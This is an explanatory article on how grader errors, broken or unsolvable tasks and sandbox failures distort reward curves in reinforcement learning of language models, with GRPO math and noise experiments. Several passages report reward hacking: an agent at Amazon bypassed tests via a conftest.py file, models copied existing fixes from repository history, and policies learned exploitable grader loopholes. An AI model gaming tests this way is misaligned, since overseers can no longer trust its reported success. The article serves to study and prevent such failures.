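# How broken tasks and grader errors distort reward curves in reinforcement learning

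## What a reward curve shows and where errors enter it

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a scoring rule turns the attempt into a number (the reward), and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. With language models, developers often use verifiable rewards, where software checks the attempt by comparing a final answer with a key or running submitted code against tests. Barber and Denain, who gathered views from 18 people in the field for a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, date the current wave of this kind of training to o1, a model that OpenAI trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers.

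Startups and data contractors now sell such tasks to AI laboratories, mostly for $200 to $2,000 each. Barber and Denain cite an estimate that a laboratory then spends about $2,400 on computing for each task in training. Their interviewees named quality control at scale as the main bottleneck. A set of several thousand tasks is likely to include some broken ones.

The *policy* is the model being trained, viewed as a rule for choosing outputs or actions. A *rollout* is one attempt by the policy at one task, from prompt to graded result. The *environment* consists of the task prompt, the files and tools the policy can use, and the system that runs and scores the attempt. The *grader*, which many papers call a verifier, is the program or model within the environment that assigns each attempt a reward. The *reward curve* plots mean reward against training steps or compute.

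The reward curve records the rewards the grader gave. The people running the training care about the *intended reward*, which is the reward a faultless grader would have given based on what the task designer meant. The curve measures learning only to the extent that the two rewards agree.

### One coding task, from prompt to update

A coding task might consist of a small repository and a bug report that the repository's date-parsing function rejects 29 February in leap years. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon's training systems handle a task of this kind. The trainer starts a sandbox, an isolated container that holds the repository at a fixed earlier version. The policy reads the report, runs commands and edits files over many turns. When it stops, the trainer extracts its changes as a patch, applies the patch in a second sandbox built from the same image, and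 runs the official tests there.

In a typical task, the policy never sees the tests that grade its patch. Some of these tests failed before the fix and should now pass, while others already passed and should still pass. In the simplest scheme, the reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, including when the patch won't apply. The trainer then adjusts the policy's weights.

Amazon created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks for 122 training runs of this sort. Nobody reads rollouts at that volume, so engineers rely on averages.

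### Learning from differences within a group

The update in Amazon's runs uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a standard algorithm for this kind of training. The policy attempts the same task several times, and GRPO compares each attempt with the rest of its group. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, give the formula for the advantage, the number that sets how hard the update pushes towards or away from an attempt:

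Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here rᵢ is the reward of attempt i, μ is the mean reward of the group and σ is its standard deviation. If two of eight attempts at the date bug pass, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The update makes the passing attempts more likely and the failing ones less likely.

If all eight attempts at a task pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the policy learns only from differences within a group of attempts at one task. A task that always gets a reward of 0 lowers the mean on the reward curve but contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. A task that always gets a reward of 1 also contributes nothing to it, and *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that such tasks take up a growing share of the batch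 as training converges. Some teams therefore drop groups with uniform rewards before the update. If they also drop them before logging the mean, the curve leaves out the unsolvable tasks and describes a different set of tasks.

The advantage is calculated from the grader's verdicts, so a wrong verdict can give a bad attempt a large advantage. If seven attempts fail and the grader wrongly passes the eighth, the eighth gets an advantage of about +2.65, compared with +1 for a correct attempt in a group where half succeed.

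Some teams use other algorithms, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), which compares an attempt's reward with the prediction of a separately trained value network. The rewards still come from the grader.

### What engineers read into the curve

Software documentation gives a fair picture of how people usually read a reward curve, since it tells customers what to look for. Fireworks' *monitor training*, a help page from a company that sells fine-tuning, calls the reward curve the most important metric. It says that an upward trend means the model is learning and a plateau means it may have converged. Amazon's *Monitoring RFT training* lists a plateau both as a sign of poor learning and as a reason to stop. The practitioner von Csefalvay, in *The post-training instrument cluster*, also treats the curve as the main indicator of whether the model is learning, but warns that it needs more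 careful interpretation than the loss curve of ordinary fine-tuning.

A reward curve needs careful reading even when the grader is perfect. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide warns that each training step averages over different tasks, so values from one step to the next are not directly comparable. It recommends the mean over a fixed validation set as the steadier number. This reduces sampling noise but doesn't correct grader errors, because the same grader scores the validation set.

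A rising curve shows that more attempts pass the grader. Engineers infer that more attempts complete the task, but the inference fails if the policy has found something the grader accepts by mistake. For this reason, OpenAI tells users in its guide to inspect the finished model.

A flat curve is harder to read. Imagine three runs, each on 100 equally weighted tasks, and each levelling off at 0.70:

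- In the first run every task is sound and the policy solves 70 of them.
- In the second, 30 tasks cannot pay out, and the policy solves everything else. It has reached the *achievable ceiling*, the mean reward of a policy that solves every solvable task as intended.
- In the third the policy solves 50 tasks properly and collects on another 20 through weak tests.

The three curves could be identical, even though more training might help the first run, is pointless in the second, and may well make the model worse in the third. Fireworks lists a broken evaluator among the causes of a curve that stays flat or very low, along with a format mismatch and a task too hard for the base model.

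The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes an earlier model whose reward curve rose slowly. The engineers first blamed the learning algorithm, so they tuned its settings and tried new variants. When they later audited a sample of early rollouts, they found that roughly 16% contained at least one failure that came from the sandbox.

A sudden rise in a reward curve can come from a policy finding a loophole or from real learning, and the shape of the rise alone doesn't show which. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), two models from different families had little signal for a long stretch on synthetic programming puzzles, and then the share of problems they fully solved rose abruptly. One of them showed the same pattern on a bouncing-ball simulation. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation in which a policy masters short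 problems first, gets almost no reward on the next length up for a long time, and then improves quickly once successes become frequent enough to learn from.

### The kinds of error

A grader can err by rewarding an attempt that does not do what the task asks (a *false positive*) or by withholding reward from one that does (a *false negative*). The date-parsing task can illustrate the common causes of both errors.

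**Unsolvable task.** One of the hidden tests tries to download a calendar file from a website, but the sandbox blocks network access, so no patch can pass.

A test can be too strict. For example, a bug report calls for an error on invalid dates, but the test requires an exact error message that isn't in the report. A correct patch passes only if its author happens to choose the same words.

A mistake in the answer key can cause both false failures and false passes. For example, if a test requires a function to accept 29 February 2100, a correct patch fails because 2100 is not a leap year, while a patch that treats every fourth year as a leap year passes.

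**Weak test.** The test checks only 29 February 2024, so a patch that makes an exception for that date passes without fixing the bug. Real tests can be even weaker. Yan and colleagues checked tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a much-audited set of bug-fixing tasks, and found two that an empty patch passed.

The trainer can record an environment failure as a zero. For example, if the machine runs out of disk space halfway through the tests, the trainer records 0 even though the tests produced no verdict.

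A *broken task* is one whose prompt, environment or grader makes its reward unreliable in either direction. An *unsolvable task* is the narrower case in which no correct attempt can earn the reward. The task with the empty-patch loophole is broken, but any attempt can earn its reward, so it raises the curve, while an unsolvable task keeps the curve low. Incorrect attempts can still earn reward on an unsolvable task, as when the test with the wrong leap year passes wrong code.

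A task with a pass rate of zero may be unsolvable or just too hard for the current policy, and the two cases look the same during training because every rollout scores zero. One founder whom Barber and Denain interviewed wanted to exclude tasks at 0% unless a second person had solved them blind, because such tasks might be infeasible. Other interviewees asked for at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts, and one source suggested keeping some tasks at 0% because they can become learnable later.

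Whether a task is solvable can even depend on the machine, since the same patch can earn a reward of 1 on one cluster and 0 on another. Yan and colleagues ran the 500 reference patches of SWE-bench Verified (the *gold solutions*, supplied with the tasks as correct) under different execution conditions. The verdict changed for fifteen patches, eleven of them when outbound network traffic was denied.

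### Crashes and timeouts

Rollouts spoiled by environment failures can be thrown away, but doing so involves judgement. Scoring them as policy failures distorts training. If seven of eight attempts pass and the eighth would have passed but for a server crash, the group should carry no learning signal. Scoring the crash as 0 gives that attempt an advantage of −2.65, which strongly pushes the policy away from whatever it did there. *iCoder-27B* (2026), on a coding model whose training involved compilers and hardware simulators, reports that "infrastructure failure was being learned as policy failure."

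The trainer has to discard faulty episodes before it computes the group's mean. The trainer in *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) does this, because masking them afterwards would leave their false zeros in the statistics that every other attempt is measured against.

Teams differ on which failures they treat as environment faults. The *ClawGym II* (2026) system discards rollouts with explicit sandbox errors, such as failed initialization. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), the trainer masks transient network and sandbox faults but gives zero for timeouts, unparseable output and running out of memory. Giving zero is defensible because a policy can waste its time or fill its memory on its own, but it can be wrong when the environment is at fault. Many of the timeouts in KAT-Coder's training, for example, came from overfull disks on the sandbox hosts. Excluding every crashed rollout would also cause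 problems, because a policy that runs arbitrary code can cause nearly any crash and could avoid a zero that way. *Explore More, Drift Less* concedes that there is no known way to separate policy-caused failures from environment faults exactly for such agents.

*Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a paper on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, found infrastructure errors in roughly 27% of the original trials and excluded those trials from its analysis. These were evaluation runs, so the figure does not carry over to training, though training uses similar infrastructure.

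### Four points of entry

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, sort grader errors by where they get into the loop.

Errors can first enter in the reference, which is the answer key or the expected values in a test. The reference can be wrong, as with the year 2100, or incomplete, as when a key lists only one of an equation's two valid solutions. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports training environments with swapped arguments, wrongly scaled units and wrong references.

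The next step, extraction and configuration, finds the answer in the policy's output and sets up the comparison. A mathematics grader that extracts only boxed answers may return 0 for a correct answer written in a sentence. In KAT-Coder's training, environment variables set when a sandbox started overrode system settings, and some graders read the wrong values. This class of bug flipped the reward on about 6–7% of samples.

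The third point where errors enter is the checker, which may be a comparison rule, a test suite or a model acting as judge. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a grader that compares strings and so treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. The weak date test is also a checker error.

The last source of error is access, meaning that the policy can alter the grader or its surroundings. An agent at Amazon once bypassed the tests with a file named conftest.py, which the Python test runner pytest loads automatically. The trainer now excludes test-configuration files from the patch.

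Leaked solutions fit this scheme less neatly. In *Maco-RL* (2026), models retrieved the official fix from a repository's version history or copied a finished implementation from a build folder. They didn't tamper with the grader, and the code worked. The reward was still a false positive if the task was meant to have the policy write the fix, and a curve made of such successes measures skill at finding existing code. Crashes also fall outside the scheme, because they have no verdict until the trainer assigns one.

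### Random and systematic errors

Where an error enters matters for repairing it. What it does to training depends more on whether the policy's behaviour can influence it.

Gupta and Joshi call a grader's error *random* if its probability depends only on whether the attempt is correct, not on the task or anything else about the attempt. A grader that reverses one verdict in ten at random makes such errors. Under this grader, correct attempts still score higher on average, and the policy can raise its average score only by being correct more often. The fraction of the true signal that remains is Youden's J, which is one minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate.

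An error is *systematic* if it depends on some property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. A grader that rejects every fraction makes systematic false negatives, and the policy can learn to write decimals instead, which does little harm. If a grader makes systematic false positives, the policy can learn to produce whatever triggers the undeserved reward. Such an error is *exploitable* if the policy can trigger it often enough for training to reinforce the behavior.

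A wrong answer key is partly a broken task and partly a grader error, because it belongs to the task and every attempt is graded against the same wrong answer. If all eight attempts give the right answer, they all score 0 and the scores don't change the policy. If one attempt gives the key's wrong answer, GRPO pushes the policy towards that answer.

*Avalon-M1* cautions that some zeros from infrastructure failures correlate with the policy's behaviour and so bias learning. Teams may dismiss these failures as harmless noise because they look random. A sandbox with too little memory, for instance, might crash mainly when the policy runs the full test suite before submitting. Scoring these crashes as zero would teach the policy to skip its own checks.

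## How grader errors and unsolvable tasks change the curve in theory

Random errors are the easiest kind to analyse, because the grader treats all correct attempts alike and all incorrect attempts alike. Let p be the true pass rate, the share of attempts that do what the task asks, and let FP and FN be the grader's false-positive and false-negative rates. The grader passes a correct attempt with probability 1 − FN and an incorrect one with probability FP, so the mean reward on the curve, q, is

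q = p(1 − FN) + (1 − p)FP = FP + J·p

where J is Youden's J, 1 − FP − FN. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, prove the same relation for the expected reward of a single attempt.

If a grader has a 10% false positive rate and a 20% false negative rate, J is 0.7. When the true pass rate rises from 0.20 to 0.80, the reward curve rises from 0.24 to 0.66. The curve starts too high, ends too low, and shows a gain of 0.42 instead of 0.60. A policy that never succeeds would still score 0.10 with this grader, and a perfect policy would score 0.80.

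Engineers who know both error rates can recover the true pass rate as (q − FP)/J, but knowing J alone isn't enough. With the grader above, a reading of 0.45 means a true pass rate of 0.50. A grader with 30% false positives and no false negatives has the same J of 0.7, but with that grader a reading of 0.45 means a true pass rate of 0.21.

### What reaches the update

GRPO scores each attempt against the mean of its group. A false-positive rate of 10% adds 0.10 to the constant part of every attempt's expected reward and to the group mean, so subtracting the mean removes it. The difference between the pass rates of correct and incorrect attempts remains, and it is (1 − FN) − FP, which equals J. In the example, a correct attempt's expected reward is 0.7 higher than an incorrect one's, whereas with a perfect grader it would be 1 higher.

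Gupta and Joshi note that this scaling by J is exact only for algorithms that just subtract the mean. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) shows that the expected lead then becomes J/σ, where σ = √(q(1 − q)) is the standard deviation of the rewards the grader actually gave.

Dividing by σ only partly undoes the damage from grader errors. The trainer normalizes actual rewards, which are still zeros and ones. Their variance is J²p(1 − p), which comes from real differences between attempts, plus the variance added by the grader's mistakes. Because of this added variance, σ doesn't shrink in proportion to J. At a true pass rate of 0.20, the expected lead is 2.5 with a perfect grader and 1.64 with the grader in the example, so about 66% of the signal remains. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier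 Costs*, argues that the division does undo the damage, because random reversals only shrink and shift the expected reward, and GRPO's normalization ignores both changes. Hou acknowledges the extra variance but treats it as a second-order effect.

Normalization completely cancels any correction made to the rewards beforehand by subtracting FP and dividing by J. Cai and colleagues, who propose that correction, therefore use it in place of the normalized advantage.

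### The flow equation

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) ask whether random errors only slow training or also change its outcome. They treat each prompt as a bandit problem, a repeated choice among a few options with uncertain payouts. The options are the policy's recurring approaches to the prompt, some correct and some incorrect. The simplest version has one of each, and a single adjustable number (a logit) sets the probability p that the policy takes the correct one.

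The derivation has three steps. The expected advantage of a correct attempt exceeds that of an incorrect one by J/σ. The expected change in the logit is that gap multiplied by p(1 − p), because the policy can only compare the two options when it tries both. Turning a change in the logit into a change in probability brings in another factor of p(1 − p), since a probability close to 0 or 1 barely moves. With η as the learning rate, the result is

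dp/dt = η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

Rad and colleagues write the equation for the share of incorrect attempts, which only reverses its sign.

With a perfect grader, the right-hand side simplifies to η[p(1 − p)]^(3/2). Progress is fastest at a pass rate of 0.50 and slow near 0 and 1. At 0.05, it is about 8% of the maximum rate. The theory therefore predicts a slow start, a steep rise and a flat top for a single task even when there are no errors.

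The fuller version has many correct and incorrect options. Its speed also depends on how concentrated the policy is on a few of them, and it falls when the incorrect attempts are spread over many different mistakes. The direction still depends on J alone:

- If J is above zero, p rises towards 1 from any starting point above 0.
- If J is zero, correct and incorrect attempts pass equally often, and p has no systematic direction.
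- If J is below zero, incorrect attempts pass more often than correct ones, and p falls towards 0.

The reward curve cannot show whether J is positive or negative in a given run. Since q = FP + J·p, the observed reward changes at J times the rate of p, and the rate of p is itself proportional to J. The product contains J², which is never negative, so in this theory the observed reward rises whether the policy is learning the task or unlearning it.

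For positive J, Rad and colleagues conclude that grader errors slow training but don't change where the policy ends up. Their rule of thumb is that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps, which holds near a pass rate of 0.50. At a pass rate of 0.10, with 25% errors in each direction (also J = 0.5), the equation gives about a third of the speed with an error-free grader.

False negatives also slow improvement near the end of the run. When a policy is nearly perfect and the grader makes no false negatives, failures are rare and σ is close to zero, so dividing by σ enlarges the update from each remaining failure. False negatives keep σ well above zero, which removes this effect. The remaining error then shrinks in proportion to 1/t instead of 1/t², where t is training time.

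### The check on Python code generation

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems. The model made eight attempts at each problem. Unit tests checked each attempt, and the trainer then randomly reversed the results at fixed rates. The researchers ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run, with no penalty for drifting from the starting model. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first try.

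The values in the last column below are calculated from the observed-reward equation, using the accuracies before and after training. These are validation accuracies, used in place of the training pass rate, so the values only roughly estimate the reward an engineer would have seen.

| J | False positives | False negatives | Accuracy after training | Implied reward, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
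| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | 0.13 to 0.21 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | 0.29 to 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | 0.04 to 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | 0.74 to 0.74 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | 0.50 to 0.50 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | 0.59 to 0.60 |

Accuracy improved in every setting above the J = 0 boundary, hardly moved at it, and collapsed below it. The height of the reward curve would have been a poor guide to accuracy, since the two runs at J = 0.3 ended within 1.4 points of each other in accuracy but had implied rewards of 0.05 and 0.74. In the run where accuracy collapsed, the implied reward rose slowly.

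The collapse was much faster than the equation predicts. At J = −0.1, the policy should change slowly, yet accuracy fell by 12.6 points, while runs at J = 0.3 gained only two or three. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing policy may have written longer answers that ran past the length limit. The trainer scored those answers as zero whether or not their reasoning was sound, which would have lowered J further.

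The claim about the final level remains untested. Every run with errors finished below the clean run, which we would expect whether errors only slow training or lower the final level. Rad and colleagues say that 1,410 steps are too few to tell which is true.

### Why false positives cost more on hard tasks

The two runs had the same Youden's J of 0.3, but the one with only false negatives gained 3.2 points, while the one with only false positives gained 1.8. The flow equation explains the direction of this gap through σ.

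At a pass rate of 12.8%, a grader that rejects 70% of correct attempts and makes no false positives gives a reward about 4% of the time. Every rewarded attempt is correct, and because rewards are rare, GRPO gives each one a large advantage. A grader that accepts every correct attempt and 70% of incorrect ones gives a reward about 74% of the time, but only 17% of the attempts it rewards are correct. J/σ is 1.56 for the first grader and 0.68 for the second.

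That would make learning 2.3 times as fast with false negatives as with false positives. This overstates the difference because the equation assumes very large groups. With groups of eight, about 73% would be all zeros under the false-negative grader, while 9% would have uniform rewards under the false-positive one. Calculating the expected advantages for groups of eight lowers the ratio to about 1.25. The ratio of the observed gains was 1.8. Both calculations assume that every problem has the same pass rate, which isn't true of real problem sets.

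Rad and colleagues' alternative explanation, based on the 1/t and 1/t² tails, predicts the opposite result. The faster 1/t² tail belongs to graders without false negatives, so it would favour the run that did worse. The tails also describe nearly perfect policies, and none of these runs passed 21%.

The explanation through σ implies that whether false positives are worse than false negatives depends on the task's true pass rate. If the two graders have equal error rates, false positives do more harm than false negatives when the true pass rate is below 0.50, and less harm when it is above. On an easy task most attempts are correct, so the grader has many chances to reject a correct attempt and few to accept a wrong one.

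Evidence from other GRPO runs is mixed on which error does more harm, which is consistent with the theory. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), 10% false positives lowered a small model's average score on six benchmarks from 48.4 to 46.8, while 10% false negatives lowered it to 47.8. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested each type of error at a 25% rate on introductory programming problems and found that false negatives did more harm. These tasks were fairly easy for the policy, which passed 69.6% of its own attempts under clean grading and 60.8% with false negatives. False negatives also did more harm on held-out problems, but that difference was too uncertain to count for much. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also don't conclude from their runs that false positives are intrinsically more harmful.

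Zhou and colleagues also found that 48.8% of groups had uniform rewards under clean grading. False negatives cut that share to 14.1% because they introduced apparent failures into groups where all eight attempts were correct. The policy got more gradient than in the clean run, but much of the extra gradient pushed it away from correct solutions.

### What unsolvable tasks do

If unsolvable tasks that never pay out make up 30% of the set and the pass rate on the rest climbs from 0.20 to 0.80, the curve climbs from 0.14 to 0.56. The policy has learned just as much on the solvable tasks, but the curve is lower and less steep. (How to work out the ceiling of a mixed task set is a subject for a later section.)

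*ExTra* (2026) proves that all-zero groups contribute nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. If the trainer also penalizes drift from the starting model, only that penalty remains, so attempting an unsolvable task pulls the model slightly back towards its starting point.

Attempts at unsolvable tasks still cost money, about $240,000 for 100 tasks at the computing cost per task that Barber and Denain cite. A trainer that discards uniform groups and samples more until the batch is full avoids weak updates, but the extra attempts add to the cost.

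Very hard tasks waste nearly as many attempts as unsolvable ones. If attempts are independent and each passes with probability p, the chance that all G attempts in a group receive the same reward, and so provide no signal, is p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight, this is under 1% at a pass rate of 0.50, 66% at 0.05, 92% at 0.01, and 100% at 0. Hou describes a 1-billion-parameter model that solved 0.08% of grade-school mathematics problems when prompted without examples. At that rate, a full run of 6,400 groups would have yielded about 40 with any signal. The problems were solvable, and putting three worked examples in the prompt raised the success rate to 18.3%.

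Uniform groups are common in ordinary runs too. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports that 69% of 800 logged groups were uniform when a model made four attempts at each mathematics problem. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), the share peaked at 85% during training. Both figures include groups in which every attempt succeeded. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) counts only problems on which every attempt failed, and reports that checkpoints with a larger share of them tended to perform worse (r = −0.86). A weaker policy fails more problems anyway, so the correlation doesn't show that these problems held it back. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' report, recommends logging the share of uniform groups from the first step.

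In the flow equation, a pass rate of exactly 0 stays at 0. Rad and colleagues take this to mean that training can strengthen only solutions the policy already finds occasionally. But their analysis treats each prompt separately. In a real run, all tasks share the same weights, so practice on easier tasks can raise a hard task's pass rate above 0, though no amount of training can do this for an unsolvable task.

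An unsolvable task is worse when it also has false positives, as with the date-parsing test that wrongly expects 2100 to be a leap year. The false-negative rate is 100%, so J for this task equals minus the false-positive rate, and the task can reward only wrong behaviour. If 5% of the policy's attempts make the same mistake as the test, about a third of groups of eight will contain at least one attempt that GRPO wrongly reinforces.

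A solvable task with the same loophole also offers a competing reward for solving it properly. Each task has its own J, so a task set can have a clearly positive average J even if a few tasks have a negative one.

### Where the assumptions fail

The analysis so far covers only random errors. Cai and colleagues state this assumption and acknowledge that real graders violate it, for instance when a stock phrase makes a model judge more lenient.

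Measuring J before training can miss a shortcut that later makes J negative. In a hypothetical version of the date task, correct patches pass 80% of the time because one test is flaky. Ordinary wrong patches always fail, but a wrong patch that makes an exception for 29 February 2024 always passes. If 5% of wrong attempts use this shortcut, the false-positive rate is 5% and J is 0.75. But the shortcut receives an average reward of 1.0, compared with 0.8 for the real fix, so GRPO favours the shortcut. As the shortcut spreads, the false-positive rate rises, and J falls to −0.2 once all wrong attempts use it.

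In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) find that a grader's average error rate doesn't determine how its errors affect training. Gupta and Joshi surveyed 58 studies and report that nobody has yet extended the flow analysis to errors that a policy can learn to exploit.

Real errors can also depart from the theory in milder ways. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes runs with weak but genuine test suites, where J was well above zero. The theory predicts that wrong solutions that pass the tests will slowly die out in such runs. In two of three model families, their share stayed flat instead, even after training for twice as long. The lack of growth agrees with the theory, and the predicted decline may need more time to appear.

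Many teams also add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from the starting model. Training then settles at a pass rate below 1, where the reward and the penalty balance, and a weaker reward signal lowers that rate. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that random errors make it strictly lower, however long training runs. Rad and colleagues likewise find that with a KL penalty the final pass rate depends on J, so "rate, not fate" no longer holds.

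The loss in this proof can be very small, depending on the strength of the penalty. With a starting pass rate of 0.20 and a very strong penalty (a coefficient of 1 in El Mansouri and colleagues' formula), the policy's pass rate settles at about 0.68 under a perfect grader and about 0.50 under a grader with 10% false positives and 20% false negatives. With a coefficient of 0.1, both pass rates exceed 0.999.

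The limited budget probably matters more often. A run that learns at 60% of the clean speed will usually stop at a lower pass rate, even if in theory it would catch up given unlimited time.

### The curve shapes that follow

The table lists what the equations predict for each kind of error alone. The last row extends the same reasoning beyond the theory of random errors to behaviour that the grader wrongly rewards.

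| Error | Observed reward | True pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random false negatives, J above 0 | Slow rise to a ceiling of 1 − FN, with a long tail | Rises late |
| Random false positives, J above 0 | Starts at or above FP, then a compressed rise | Rises late, especially on hard tasks |
| J at 0 | Flat at FP | Flat |
| J below 0 | Slight rise towards FP | Falls |
| Unsolvable tasks that never pay | Normal shape, scaled down by the share of solvable tasks | Normal on the solvable tasks |
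| False positives the policy can learn to trigger | Steep rise, perhaps after a long flat stretch | Stalls or falls |

Different faults can produce the same curve. A perfect policy levels off at 0.80 if the grader randomly rejects 20% of correct attempts, and also if 20% of the tasks are unsolvable. You can distinguish the two cases by looking at the rewards within each group of attempts at the same task. With random rejections, about 83% of groups of eight contain both passes and failures, so the trainer keeps making updates that have no useful direction. With unsolvable tasks, all attempts in a group get the same reward, so the reward-driven updates stop.

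## Experiments with random reward errors and wrong answer keys

Researchers measure how much grader errors harm training by taking a task with a reliable grader, corrupting a known share of its verdicts during training, and scoring the trained model with the original grader. The effect depends on how many verdicts are wrong and on whether the same errors recur each time a task comes up.

### Flipping whole groups and single attempts

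In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye trained Qwen3 8B, an open model, on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP dataset. Each problem has three unit tests, and the reward is the share of tests that pass. They used GRPO without a KL penalty and sampled 16 attempts at each problem. In the main experiment, each time a problem came up, there was a fixed probability that the trainer would reverse every test result for all 16 attempts.

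The scores below come from 90 held-out problems with correct grading, averaged over two late checkpoints and three to six runs per setting. The untrained model scored 0.487.

| Groups flipped | Average signal left | Score after training | Difference from clean run, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.890 | – |
| 10% | 80% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 60% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
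| 30% | 40% | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 20% | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 0% | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

The second column follows from the formula for the advantage. Reversing a whole group negates every advantage in it, so at a flip rate of p the average advantage is 1 − 2p times the clean one. At a 30% flip rate, the average advantage fell by 60%, but the policy's score fell by only about 2 points. The intervals are wide enough to allow a loss of nearly 3 points at 20%, and the paper claims no safe threshold.

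The training budget helps explain the small losses. Each step used 48 problems, so 260 steps went through the training set about 33 times. At a flip rate of 20%, a typical problem therefore received about 27 correct verdicts, which outweighed the roughly 7 reversed ones.

At a rate of 10%, reversing the results of individual attempts or individual tests lowered the best score by 3.0 to 4.6 points for Qwen3 8B and a second model, GLM4 9B. Errors shared by the whole group lowered it by only 0.5 to 1.4 points. Most of these settings had only one or two runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

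Part of it probably comes from groups in which all 16 attempts are correct, where false failures cause the damage that Zhou and colleagues observed. Reversing all the rewards in such a group leaves them equal, so there is no update, but reversing each reward with a 10% probability puts at least one false failure into 81% of these groups.

The way the trainer drew errors also explains why Plesner and colleagues could not tell whether false positives or false negatives do more harm. When they varied the two rates separately, the trainer made one draw per group for each kind of error. With 30% false negatives and 10% false positives, 63% of groups keep their advantages, 3% have them reversed, and 34% get equal rewards and no update. Swapping the two rates gives the same percentages.

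Two smaller checks tested a different task and a different model. On multiple-choice science questions, Qwen3 8B rose from 0.540 to 0.600 with clean rewards and to 0.603 with rewards flipped in 30% of groups, in one run each. On the Python problems, Llama 3.1 8B peaked at 0.658 with clean rewards, then fell to 0.505 by the end of training, which makes any effect of the flips hard to see.

Training was not robust to every imperfect grader. When a 4-billion-parameter model judged the code in place of the unit tests, the policy's true score peaked at 0.704 and then declined while the judge's reward kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true score peaked at 0.871. The policy can influence a judge's errors because they depend on what the code looks like. This may explain the decline, but there was only one run per judge, so the cause remains uncertain.

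### Flips by question, and training without clipping

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed rewards by question, so all attempts at an affected question shared the error. In Gupta and Joshi's summary of the results, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, when the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed, compared with 75.85% after clean training. It learned nothing when 50% were reversed. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theory of random errors predicts only slower learning.

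The drop to 72.02% is small, but the starting score of 4.82% makes the result harder to interpret. A capable model that scores so low is probably failing partly because it doesn't present its answers in the expected format, and it can easily learn that format even from a very noisy reward.

El Mansouri and colleagues flipped the rewards of individual attempts and saw much larger losses in some models. Gupta and Joshi report that the losses ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points. These runs used a fixed number of passes over the data and a KL penalty, without clipping.

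Clipping, a standard part of GRPO and PPO, limits how far one batch can move the policy. The trainer divides a token's current probability by its probability when the policy produced the attempt. Once an update has pushed this ratio outside a set range (0.80 to 1.28 in Plesner and colleagues' runs), pushing it further doesn't improve the training objective. In a short follow-up, restoring clipping raised the noisy baseline by about 6 points, so some of the performance loss came from the training setup.

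### Corrections for known error rates

If engineers know how often a grader errs, they can try to adjust the update. Cai and colleagues propose two ways of doing this.

The backward correction replaces each reward r with (r − FP)/J, where FP and FN are the false positive and false negative rates and J = 1 − FP − FN. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, a pass counts as 1.29 and a failure as −0.14. A correct attempt passes 80% of the time, so its corrected reward averages exactly 1. An incorrect attempt passes 10% of the time, so its corrected reward averages 0.

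The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. In the same example, it gives each pass a weight of 0.2 and each failure −0.8. Correct attempts then receive an average weight of 0, and incorrect ones −0.7. Lowering the probability of only the incorrect attempts still makes correct ones more likely, because the probabilities must add up to 1.

The backward correction divides by J, so it amplifies random variation when J is small. Its results worsened when Cai and colleagues deliberately gave it error rates that were too high, while the forward correction's results hardly changed. El Mansouri and colleagues show that, with their own correction, the average gradient equals the clean gradient for Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. For standard GRPO, the correction would also need the standard deviation of the clean rewards, which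 the trainer can only estimate.

While J is positive, random errors shrink the average update but don't change its direction. Any such correction therefore only restores the update's size, which a higher learning rate would also do, and its balance against a KL penalty. It can't identify which verdicts were wrong.

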